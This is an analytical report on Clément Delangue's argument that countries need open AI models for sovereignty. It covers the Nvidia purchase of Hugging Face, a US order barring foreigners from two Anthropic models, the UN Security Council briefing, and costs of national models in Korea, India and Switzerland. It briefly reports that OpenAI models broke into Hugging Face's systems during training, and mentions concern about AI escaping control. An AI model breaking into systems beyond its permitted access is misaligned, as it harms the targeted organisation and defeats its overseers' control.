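# Clément Delangue's argument for national AI sovereignty through open models

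## Who Clément Delangue is, and what open models and sovereign AI are

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the main public website for sharing AI models. He argues that a few companies in a few countries should not control AI, and that open models, whose files anyone can download and run, let everyone else build their own. Many governments now pursue a related aim, which they call sovereign AI. Delangue addresses them as the head of the company whose site distributes most of the world's open models. In September 2026 he agreed to sell Hugging Face to Nvidia, the American firm whose chips do most of the world's AI computing.

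### Hugging Face and how it earns money

Delangue founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 with two other Frenchmen, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, and they named it after an emoji. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers. The company changed course after 2018, when its engineers published free code for running the language models that Google and others had begun to release. That code grew into a library called Transformers, and its users needed somewhere to put the models they made. Hugging Face built a site where developers can upload a model's files with a description and a licence, and anyone else can download the model, change it and upload the changed version.

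When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced the purchase in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, he reported that the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The users included more than 200,000 companies. Many of the models are altered or compressed versions of a much smaller number of originals.

Downloading a public model costs nothing, and the people who upload models earn nothing from the downloads. Eric Hartford, who made a popular open model called Dolphin, complained to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, that he would be rich if he earned a dollar per download. Hugging Face makes money by selling subscriptions that give organisations private storage and control over who sees what, renting out compute (the chips and machine time needed to train or run a model),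 and charging for support from its engineers. The business is small by industry standards. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year.

Delangue has said that he and his co-founders built Hugging Face to do well if open source does well. A ministry or a bank that picks an open model might become a subscriber, while one that signs a contract with OpenAI has little reason to visit the site. Delangue's company therefore stands to gain when governments follow his advice to build on open models. He may still be right, but his claims about cost and security need support from people without a commercial interest in the matter.

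### What a user can do with an open model and with a closed one

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short program that runs it. Control over the model depends on who has the file.

The owner of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and users reach the model through a paid service or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models this way. The developer of an open-weight model ("open model" for short) publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does with its OLMo models.

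Suppose two health ministries each want a tool that summarises patient records for doctors. One uses a US company's API. It can start within days, without buying chips, and it gets a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. But every record goes to machines the company runs. The company can raise its price, retire the model version the ministry tested the tool on, change how the model behaves, or close the account, and the US government can order it to do so. The ministry may be able to claim damages under its contract, but it has no copy of the model to run itself.

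The other ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, so the records stay in the building. Its engineers can keep the same version for ten years, and they can train it further on local medical notes. This further training is called adaptation, and the model it starts from is the base model. Adaptation costs a small fraction of what it costs to train a model from scratch, which means starting with random parameters and supplying all the data and compute needed. The ministry must pay for servers and for people who can repair the system at night, while the API customer covers these costs only as part of its bill.

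Once a health ministry has downloaded a model, it can keep running it on its own computers even if the developer or Hugging Face deletes the model's page. But the developer may keep its next model closed, leaving the ministry with an increasingly outdated one. Licences can also restrict who may use a model. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence did not grant companies based in the European Union the right to use the ones that could read images. A ministry could still run a downloaded model in breach of its licence, but it is unlikely to do so.

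The downloaded file also doesn't show the ministry what data the model was trained on. Its engineers can test the model's answers, but they can't check how much text in the national language the training data included, or whether someone planted harmful material there. With a fully open model, they can inspect that data. If the developer stops working on it, another group with enough compute can repeat the training and continue the work, which makes a fully open model the hardest kind to take away.

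### Sovereign AI and its layers

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI that no foreign company or government can cut off or control. This standard is demanding because an AI system has several layers, and a country can be independent in one and wholly dependent in another. From bottom to top, the layers are chips, the data centres that house and power them, the data on which developers train models, the models, and the applications people use.

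The ministry with its own servers controls some parts of its system more than others. It wrote the application and adapted the model with its own patient notes, and the data centre is on national soil. The base model may come from Alibaba in China or Mistral in France, but neither can withdraw it after the download. The chips are probably Nvidia's, made in Taiwan and sold under American export rules. An open model therefore frees a country from depending on the model's developer, and a fully open one also makes the training data available. Neither removes the dependence on foreign chips, which are a large part of the cost of any national model (a model built or adapted with a state's backing for its own languages, laws or institutions).

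European politicians had talked about digital sovereignty for years, mostly in relation to cloud storage and personal data. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did more than anyone to popularize the idea of sovereign AI. In 2023 he began calling on every country to build its own AI, and in February 2024 he made the same case to ministers at the World Governments Summit in Dubai.

He was also describing a source of sales for Nvidia, because a government that builds its own data centre becomes a customer for its chips instead of renting a closed model from an American company. In August 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors to expect more than $20 billion of revenue from sovereign AI in that financial year. Open models also help Nvidia sell chips. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been among its largest customers, but they are developing their own chips,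 and Forlini reports that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. Huang has said that open models already drive half of Nvidia's business, according to Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), a Chinese account of the purchase.

Huang and Delangue give governments much the same advice, but Huang emphasises the data centre, which a country has to buy, while Delangue emphasises the model, which it can download for free. The two men have had a commercial reason to agree since September 2026.

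### The Nvidia purchase

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. (The figure is a joking reference to the hugging-face emoji, which is number 129303 in Unicode, the standard list of characters.) About $11.9 billion is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is Nvidia stock meant to keep the staff, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (2026). Delangue's financial interest in open models therefore now includes completing a sale to the largest seller of AI chips.

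Huang says that Delangue approached him, a change from 2025, when, according to the *Financial Times*, Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation because its founders did not want Nvidia as their largest minority shareholder. Delangue would not confirm the offer when reporters asked, and Forlini quotes him as saying that such reports can be "quite far from reality". He said of the sale that "the planets aligned" over the summer, and that with Nvidia's support the site could reach 100 million users sooner. In July, Nvidia and Hugging Face had both backed an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, and in the same month OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during training. Huxiu also reports Huang saying that he would have liked the company to stay independent, but that there were other bidders.

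If the *Financial Times* was right, the founders judged in 2025 that even a minority stake would endanger the platform's independence. A year later they sold the whole company. In explaining the sale, Delangue talked about growth but did not say why full ownership is safer than a minority stake.

Nvidia has offered a set of promises as a safeguard. Hugging Face will operate independently and stay open to the whole field, users can still upload and download the models they choose, the site will support other makers' chips, and nobody will have to use Nvidia's compute to build on it. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page by Inside the Suits that tracks corporate promises, compares Huang's words with the notice Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator. The filing includes the promises on openness, uploads and rival chips, but the promise not to require Nvidia compute appears only in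 Huang's own statements. The filing is also addressed to investors and does not give a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta a contract to enforce.

Critics doubt that promises can outweigh the owner's incentives. Hartford calls the Transformers library the gatekeeper for new releases, since most people find a model awkward to use if the library does not support it. He expects the library to tilt towards Nvidia's chips under Nvidia's ownership, even without a conspiracy, because the people who maintain it will work for Nvidia. The technology site *The Register* wanted regulators to block the deal. In Huxiu's retelling, it compared Nvidia to a carmaker that buys both the main fuel distributor and the main school for mechanics. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, US Justice Department officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture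 a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals.

The purchase does not affect a ministry that has already downloaded its model, because Nvidia cannot recall the file. The library's code is also open, so others could copy it and maintain their own version, at some expense. The risk is that Nvidia could later show its own models first on the site, where it has more than 500. It could also let support for other chips fall behind, so a country trying to leave Nvidia's hardware would wait longer for new models to work on anything else. A country that gets its chips from Nvidia and its models through Hugging Face would then depend on one company for both.

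The sale caused concern in Europe. Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted that it would worry EU regulators, both for its size and for its effect on the bloc's digital sovereignty. Hugging Face has French founders and close ties to French engineers, but it was already an American company before Nvidia made its offer, so the deal does not move it out of European jurisdiction. Europe, like everyone else outside Nvidia, stands to lose a distributor that does not also sell chips.

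The promises were soon tested when NVIDIA announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned after mounting pressure over his private life, and that Kress would stand in for him. Delangue wrote on X that it was a very sad day, and that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI harder than ever. Eleven days later the board reinstated Huang, within days of its chair saying that it "does not intend" to do so, according to Nolan (2026), *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. On 6 December Delangue said on American television that the scandal was almost like a smear campaign, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

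Nvidia's board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government and was therefore confident that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The US government's view thus influenced the choice of who runs the company that is to own Hugging Face. A state that wants AI beyond the control of any foreign government has reason to keep its own copies of the models it relies on.

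Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face has not closed. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that Delangue said Nvidia's leadership changes had not derailed it. Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after completion, whether developers can still upload models built for AMD's or Intel's chips and whether Hugging Face serves those models on equal terms.

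## Why Delangue thinks countries need open models

Delangue's case for national models begins with his claim that companies renting AI from a few large firms have to accept those firms' prices and decisions. He applied the argument to countries in a television interview in March 2026 and before the UN Security Council in September. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, which tested his claim about renting.

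### From a few companies to every country

In *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab really means* (2026), Deirdre Bosa of CNBC asked Delangue on 19 March whether Nvidia's new free software for AI agents was a gift or a land grab. He replied that Nvidia did not want a world in which only OpenAI and Anthropic train models and everyone else uses their APIs, and that such a world scared him too. He thought concentration was a much greater risk with APIs than with open models, and said it was already happening in AI for writing code. In an undated remark quoted in CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Clement Delangue*, he called concentration of power probably one of the biggest risks in AI, and open models "kind of like a counterforce".

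He blames much of this on a change of habits in American labs. In a talk posted in June, *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), he said that US researchers used to share their work freely, but then the labs became secretive and concentrated on making money. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design that the T in ChatGPT stands for. Secrecy explains why outsiders can't get the best models, but the small number of firms able to make them has more to do with the price of compute, and publishing a finished model does not make the next one cheaper to train from scratch.

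In the same talk, Delangue discussed companies that send all their data and queries to an API provider and build nothing themselves. He said the provider will "milk you as much as possible with their margins" and may also launch a rival to the customer's product at a price the customer can't match. This advice was for businesses. He was talking to Pomel, an early investor in Hugging Face whose company sells software for monitoring computer systems.

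Only part of Delangue's argument about companies applies to countries. A health ministry has to worry about the price of a model, but not about OpenAI competing with it. Its larger worry is that the model's owner will withdraw or alter a model that doctors rely on, or that the owner's government will order the owner to do so. The case for countries therefore rests mostly on a danger that Delangue's commercial examples don't cover.

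Delangue told Bosa that "every single country in the world" should be able to build its own models, so that people can build on that country's values and decide for themselves what to do with the technology. He said American models would carry democratic and entrepreneurial values. If one country dominated open models, he argued, using China as an example, its models' biases could spread into applications that people everywhere use daily.

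But a country doesn't have one set of values, and a national model will reflect the choices of whoever pays for it. A government that censors newspapers can train a model to censor too, and "every single country" includes that government. Its citizens might be freer with a foreign model. Open models reduce the problem because a citizen with a decent computer can download a different one, but only if the government doesn't block access to it.

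Delangue then argues that open models let people outside the big labs build AI. He described openness to Pomel as a gradient from closed APIs to fully open models, and gave Hugging Face's small language model, SmolLM, as an example of the open end. He said each move towards openness gives more control to companies, individuals, nonprofits and universities.

He also told CNBC that nobody can really lock users into open software. If Nvidia's work disappoints them, they can fork it (copy the code and develop their own version). He called concentration in open source "almost impossible". That is hard to reconcile with his worry about China. He said in the same interview that in 2025 people downloaded more Chinese open models than American ones for the first time, and that Chinese models now made up most downloads even in the United States. Users can only switch to a model that somebody has published,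 so the freedom to switch would be worth little if one country published all the good ones.

Delangue's last reason for building AI is that it teaches people things that renting doesn't. He compared AI to software, where companies that had never written any struggled at first, then learned how and saw its value. Pomel agreed that everyone should build, but said the investment brings no return at the start, and by the time a company has customised a model, a better commercial one has come out, so the company seems to have made no progress. Delangue answered that the early days of software had been similar.

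The comparison with software is less encouraging for governments, since few write their own word processor and they manage without doing so. Governments do need staff who can judge a supplier's claims and take over when the supplier fails, and people learn to do this by working on models. That is a reason to pay for a team of engineers who adapt and run models. It is a weaker reason to train a national model from scratch, especially where the engineers would leave for better pay abroad once they had finished it.

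Delangue's example of a country doing what he recommends was South Korea. He told Bosa that it had announced very big sovereign AI initiatives, with Nvidia involved, and was creating its own open models for local companies to build on. He also praised Reflection AI, an American start-up that was working with South Korea on sovereign AI. Nvidia is American too, but help from the two firms need not make the result less Korean if Korea ends up with the model files and people who understand them.

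### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and access returned later.

This is very close to the danger that sovereign AI is meant to remove. The order was based on nationality, so foreign customers could lose access to the models without breaking any rule. A ministry's record-summarising tool would have stopped working if it was built on Fable 5, but not if it used an open model on the ministry's own servers. Americans lost access too, even though the order did not target them.

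The case for an open model is weaker for difficult tasks, because anyone who had chosen Fable 5 for one would probably have had to fall back on a less capable model. Delangue accepts that open models can be somewhat worse than closed ones but thinks they are still tremendously useful. In the talk with Pomel, he cited a Stanford study which found that a small model running locally could answer 71% of everyday queries to AI assistants. That is encouraging for a ministry that mostly summarises documents, but the other 29% may include the work for which someone bought a frontier model.

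A government can also buy from two providers in different countries, which is cheaper than building a national model. An American order against Anthropic's models would not switch off a French company's API. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, recommends a similar approach, which it calls "managed interdependence". A country lists what it depends on at each layer of its AI systems, starts with the dependencies it can reduce, spreads its purchases among suppliers and partners, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. An open model kept ready on local servers fits well into this plan as a last resort. The ministry would have to test it regularly, though, because a backup that nobody has tried with real patient records may not work when it is needed.

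Governments can also restrict open models, but mainly future ones, since they can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. The US government could forbid American companies from publishing their next models, or order Hugging Face to stop serving some countries. Determined users can get around a ban on the distributor, though. Delangue told Pomel that China bans Hugging Face because it is an American company, but that the site still sees a lot of usage from there.

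Delangue's remarks in the weeks after the order only partly address its subject. In the talk with Pomel, which Datadog posted ten days after the order, he presented dependence on APIs as a commercial problem of margins and rival products. He discussed government oversight of frontier models in a 20 July podcast, *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future of Competition* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), and argued that the industry needs competition rather than consolidation. According to the CEOInterviews.AI profile, he also warned that excessive government intervention could lead to a concentration of power. The June order would illustrate that warning well, since it let one government decide who in the world could use two models.

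### The address to the Security Council

Delangue took the argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote afterwards in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that he called the meeting because of serious accidents that summer involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

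Delangue was the last of four people to brief the UN Security Council. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*. He named three gaps: between attackers and defenders, between a handful of companies and everybody else, and "between a few countries and the rest of the world". In a longer quotation in the CEOInterviews.AI profile, he then lists asymmetries of control, capabilities, compute and power.

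The French site Goodtech, in *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), reported Delangue's main point as a warning about a handful of opaque private conglomerates that monopolise the technology. That language is stronger than the quoted passage, and it leaves out states, the part that most concerned his audience of diplomats.

Open models help with some of the asymmetries on his list more than others. They give a country control over the copy it holds, and they narrow the gap in capabilities to the difference between the best open model and the best closed one. But they don't provide compute. A government with no data centre has the same legal right as the United States to run a large open model, but is much less able to do so.

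His requests to the Council were also only loosely connected to the gap between countries. He asked for global standards on monitoring AI systems and disclosing incidents, with a duty to share the full record of what an AI agent did. Those records would help small countries learn about attacks that frontier labs might otherwise keep to themselves. He also said that open tools were cheaper, more private and less restricted for organisations around the world, and based much of this claim on Hugging Face's defence against the July attack.

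Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head the two largest closed-model companies, shared Delangue's worry about concentration. Borenstein and Peltz report that both asked the world to make sure that AI's power does not end up in one company or country. Altman said that San Francisco labs alone could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But they disagree with Delangue about the remedy. Altman wants democratic governments to shape the decisions and to cooperate, and Amodei asked for common standards for testing models. Both approaches leave the models with their owners, under supervision, while Delangue wants more people to have them.

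Whether open models or government supervision is better depends on which danger one fears most. Open models are riskier if the main danger is that a very capable system escapes control, because it could happen wherever someone runs a copy. But if the main danger is that a few owners or their governments use AI to dominate everyone else, supervision by those governments does little for a country that has no say in them. The Council did not have to choose, and its members were unlikely to agree. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told them that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new structure of global governance.

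Delangue's third gap matched what many governments were discussing that week. The Center on International Cooperation counts 128 of 194 General Assembly statements that mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations that raised it four years earlier. It also cites the UN's own summary, in which control, accountability and equitable access were prominent themes, though equitable access can mean discounted use of an API that someone else controls.

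### Using an open model and building one

Delangue uses the word "build" for several different activities. When he told CNBC that every country should be able to train its own foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt, he meant training from scratch. A moment later he said that Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, had released models it "built themselves, of course, based on open source". He explained to Pomel in June that Cursor had adapted a Chinese open model by training it further. In that talk he also called all 15 million people then on Hugging Face AI builders, though many people use the site to download a model and run it unchanged. Turing Post, a newsletter that interviewed him, reports that he expects the number of people who train and fine-tune models to grow from a few million to tens of millions, which is a narrower and more useful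 count.

A country may need to do less than Delangue's slogan suggests. A government that fears only losing access can download a good open model and keep running it, without training anything. If the model handles the country's language or laws badly, engineers can adapt it. Training from scratch becomes attractive when the government distrusts what is already in the base model. Delangue's point about biases spreading from Chinese models into applications implies that adaptation may not remove them all. Even then, a fully open base model whose training data local researchers can inspect might satisfy a government that would otherwise spend years training its own.

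Using an open model takes more work than downloading it. Delangue told Turing Post that comparing open weights to a closed API is like comparing an engine to a car. Behind the API, the owner has added tools, software that directs each request, and sometimes several models working together. He meant that people judge open models unfairly when they compare the model file alone with a complete product. The same difference means that a ministry that downloads a free model still needs someone to build and maintain the rest of the system.

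Countries also need the means to build AI, not only permission. Brookings finds choke points in minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and applications, and adds talent and governance, which affect all of them. An open licence removes one of these obstacles. For South Korea, with its large electronics firms and many engineers, that may well be the one that matters. A country without reliable electricity for a data centre would gain little from permission to train a model. It could still run a small one on ordinary computers, and Delangue expects small specialised models to become more common.

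### Leadership for Washington, independence for everyone else

Delangue gives Americans another reason to support open models, which is that openness helps a country lead. He told Pomel that open research had created the American lead in AI, but that US labs then closed up while Chinese ones opened, with the odd result that many of the best open models are Chinese. He thinks the United States can regain its leadership and should fight for it. He made a similar point on X, reported in Wccftech's *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry if It Continues*, arguing that without "sharing science" the US would give countries like China an edge. This is sensible advice for a government that thinks of AI as a race. He tells other countries that they should control their own models, whoever is winning.

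Both arguments recommend that Washington allow and encourage American companies to publish strong models. An Indonesian ministry then gets a better base model for free, and the United States gains influence because developers abroad learn American tools and build on American work. This kind of leadership doesn't depend on being able to cut off anyone's access. Up to this point, Delangue can be honest with both audiences without contradicting himself.

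Delangue objects to Chinese dominance of open models because one country's biases would spread through everyone's applications, but American dominance would have the same effect with different biases. In praise of Nvidia, he told CNBC that it was providing American models "to Americans but also to the world". For a country like Indonesia, that is an improvement if it adds a second source of good models, and much less of one if American models replace Chinese ones. Other countries need several rivals to keep publishing models, without any one of them dominating.

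A government that supports open release because it helps its own country lead will have a reason to stop once it decides that rivals gain more from the models than it does. The June order showed that Washington is prepared to restrict foreigners' access to American AI when it thinks its interests require it. At the Security Council, Kratsios told allies and partners that the United States wanted them "to share in the benefits of this technology". The United States could later narrow that access, and Delangue argues that a country should not have to rely on such offers. A country that follows his advice would use American models while they are available, keep its own copies, and train enough engineers to switch to Chinese, European or local models if the supply stopped.

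## What it costs a country to have a model of its own

Keeping copies of foreign models and paying engineers to run them is cheap compared with other government computing. Training a national model from scratch costs much more, and some of the strongest supporters of open models advise most countries against it.

### The case against training from scratch

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) urges "middle powers", countries with strong technology sectors that can't compete at the frontier, to build on open models. But it calls national models trained from scratch "often an inefficient use of resources". It argues that such models soon fall behind the frontier and become obsolete, and that most of the value of AI comes from using models in hospitals, factories and offices. It would rather governments paid for good national datasets and for people who can adapt and run open models.

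Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google China and now heads the Beijing company 01.AI, gives similar advice in Capgemini's interview *Open vs. closed AI models*. He thinks almost every country outside the United States and China should take a leading open model and continue training it on local language, values and regulations. He puts the cost at a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million for training from scratch. Lee has a commercial interest in this advice. 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security.

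If this objection is right, it weakens Delangue's call for every country to train its own foundation models but supports his advice to build on open ones. In his foreword to the institute's paper, Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting digital minister, explains that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

### What the computing costs

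Engineers estimate the work of training with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Adapting the same model with 100 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, 150 times fewer, because it uses 150 times less text. A country that adapted the model with a trillion tokens would need only 15 times fewer operations than training it from scratch.

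Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open model, provides a check. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, 7% more than the rule predicts. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours. Allowing for overheads, they think a team with a working system could repeat it in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours.

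They give no price, but if a chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, repeating the run would cost roughly $18 million to $27 million. At the same efficiency, a 100-billion-token adaptation would take about 59,000 chip-hours and cost less than $200,000. Lee's few million dollars is a more realistic budget for a whole adaptation project, because a team also has to pay salaries, collect and clean data, and run experiments that fail. These figures exclude the servers needed to run the finished model for the public, which cost the same however the model was made.

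Newer designs take less computation to train from scratch than their size suggests. A.X K1, from the Korean phone company SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. With 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the figure for Apertus. CNAS's index of national projects, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, records about 73 days of training for A.X K1 on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, which is 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours.

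The best evidence against Lee's figure of a few hundred million dollars also comes from Korea. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, trained its Motif 3 model from scratch. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) estimates that this took about $15 million of compute, including experiments, and rates Motif 3 as the best open model from outside China. The estimate leaves out salaries and data, and one unusually good team may be hard to copy, but dozens of governments could afford ten times as much.

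The institute's point about obsolescence is harder to answer. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to train a new model every year or so, and frontier developers keep spending more.

### What governments have chosen

Governments have not all followed Lee's advice. In January 2026 the CNAS index listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty were model projects. Pablo Chavez, who compiles the index with two colleagues, breaks these down in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article in his newsletter, Consensus Drift: 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open model, 4 did both, and 10 did not disclose their method.

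By June the index had grown to 184 projects, about 63 of them for models. Of these, 21 train from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. (CNAS's commentary puts the share at about 40% rather than a third, perhaps because it includes projects that use both methods.) All these models are far behind the frontier, according to CNAS, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The index also counts a small university model and a billion-dollar programme as one project each.

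Of the 50 government model projects in the January data, 43 had published their weights or promised to, 26 of them under permissive licences. A country can then build its own model on one that another country paid for.

### South Korea

South Korea runs the most closely watched programme. In June 2025 the government announced a tournament to build a Korean model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones. Fifteen consortia applied and five were accepted. About every six months, judges were to drop the weakest and give its resources to the rest, until two remained.

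Kan and colleagues put the total public budget at about $350 million. In the current round, each of the three surviving teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia chips for six months. An official valued this support at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), a Korean report on the ministry's briefing.

The government is strict about what counts as Korean. In January it disqualified the internet company Naver because its model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. These are separate networks that convert pictures and sound into a form the main model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in, but the government refused to reinstate it.

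Motif filled the vacant place and was eliminated in August. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general benchmark, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said Motif was weaker on usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

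Kan and his co-authors find the result baffling. The judges may have been right that a ministry needs a supplier with a support department more than it needs ten extra points on a benchmark. But the state stopped funding the team that had done most to show that Korea could train a strong model cheaply.

All four teams in that round published their new models in July, and SK Telecom had earlier released A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The web portal Daum already uses Upstage's model to write its AI search summaries. Three consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are preparing free AI services for all Koreans, and the state is supplying 512 Nvidia chips for them this year, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). The science ministry has set 15 December for the launch of services built on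 domestic models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project* (2026).

But the 95% target is now out of reach. Officials say the field changed after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. They plan to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, about ten times the tournament's budget. The tournament will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

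Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two can coexist. He argues that companies and public bodies will use a Korean frontier model once one exists (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon also rejects the government's excuse, pointing out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government drew up its plan (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

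Korea's experience supports the Tony Blair Institute's argument about obsolescence, at least for a country that measures itself against the frontier. A ministry that only wanted a tool to summarise documents in Korean would have less reason to mind its model falling behind.

### India

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion over five years, to fund work ranging from shared computing to training courses. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model and offered the company 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If Sarvam ran them continuously, it would use about 18 million chip-hours, three times as many as the main Apertus run used.

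In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, an adaptation of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and drew criticism in India for building on a French model. It then trained models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch, showed them at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, and released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Sarvam also has an agreement to provide voice services for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, on the identity authority's own servers. It made the agreement before it had the new models, so the agreement is evidence of demand for local control and Indian languages more than of demand for models trained from scratch.

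### Switzerland

Switzerland spent less and had a more modest goal. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train Apertus on Alps, a public research supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The Swiss AI Initiative, the wider research programme behind the model, has 20 million francs from the federal universities for 2025 to 2028, in addition to computing time.

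The Swiss team wanted things it couldn't get by adapting an existing model, because a government that adapts someone else's open-weight model inherits its developer's decisions about copyright and rare languages. The team trained only on openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers to keep away, even where older collections already held their pages. It included text from more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the training data was in languages other than English. It published the training data recipes and code with the weights, all under permissive licences.

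The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton needed a model it could run privately and improve at one task, and it didn't have to pay to train one from scratch.

### How well a national model knows its country

Although it is Swiss, the larger Apertus model answered fewer questions about Switzerland correctly than two American models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the models on SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions they wrote themselves. Apertus scored 67.2%, while Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 74.3%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 71.0% with fewer than half as many parameters. Apertus did beat every other fully open model in the comparison, the best of which scored 62.2%.

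The result was the opposite for Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four official languages. Other developers have little reason to collect text in it. Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 for translation from standard written Romansh into German on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Apertus also did better at translating the five regional varieties to and from German.

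Apertus thus had an advantage in a language that bigger developers neglect, but not in facts about Switzerland, which are plentiful in German, French and English. A national model might have the same advantage in India's smaller languages, but probably not in Korean, which has a large body of text online. The Swiss researchers tested no closed models, and the newest models they compared with Apertus date from 2025, so the scores don't show how a national model compares with the best that a government could rent today. They also don't show whether Llama would have caught up in Romansh after a cheap adaptation.

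### If developers stop publishing

The main argument for paying more is that a country that only knows how to adapt base models depends on others to keep releasing new ones. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, has warned that models open today may not stay open.

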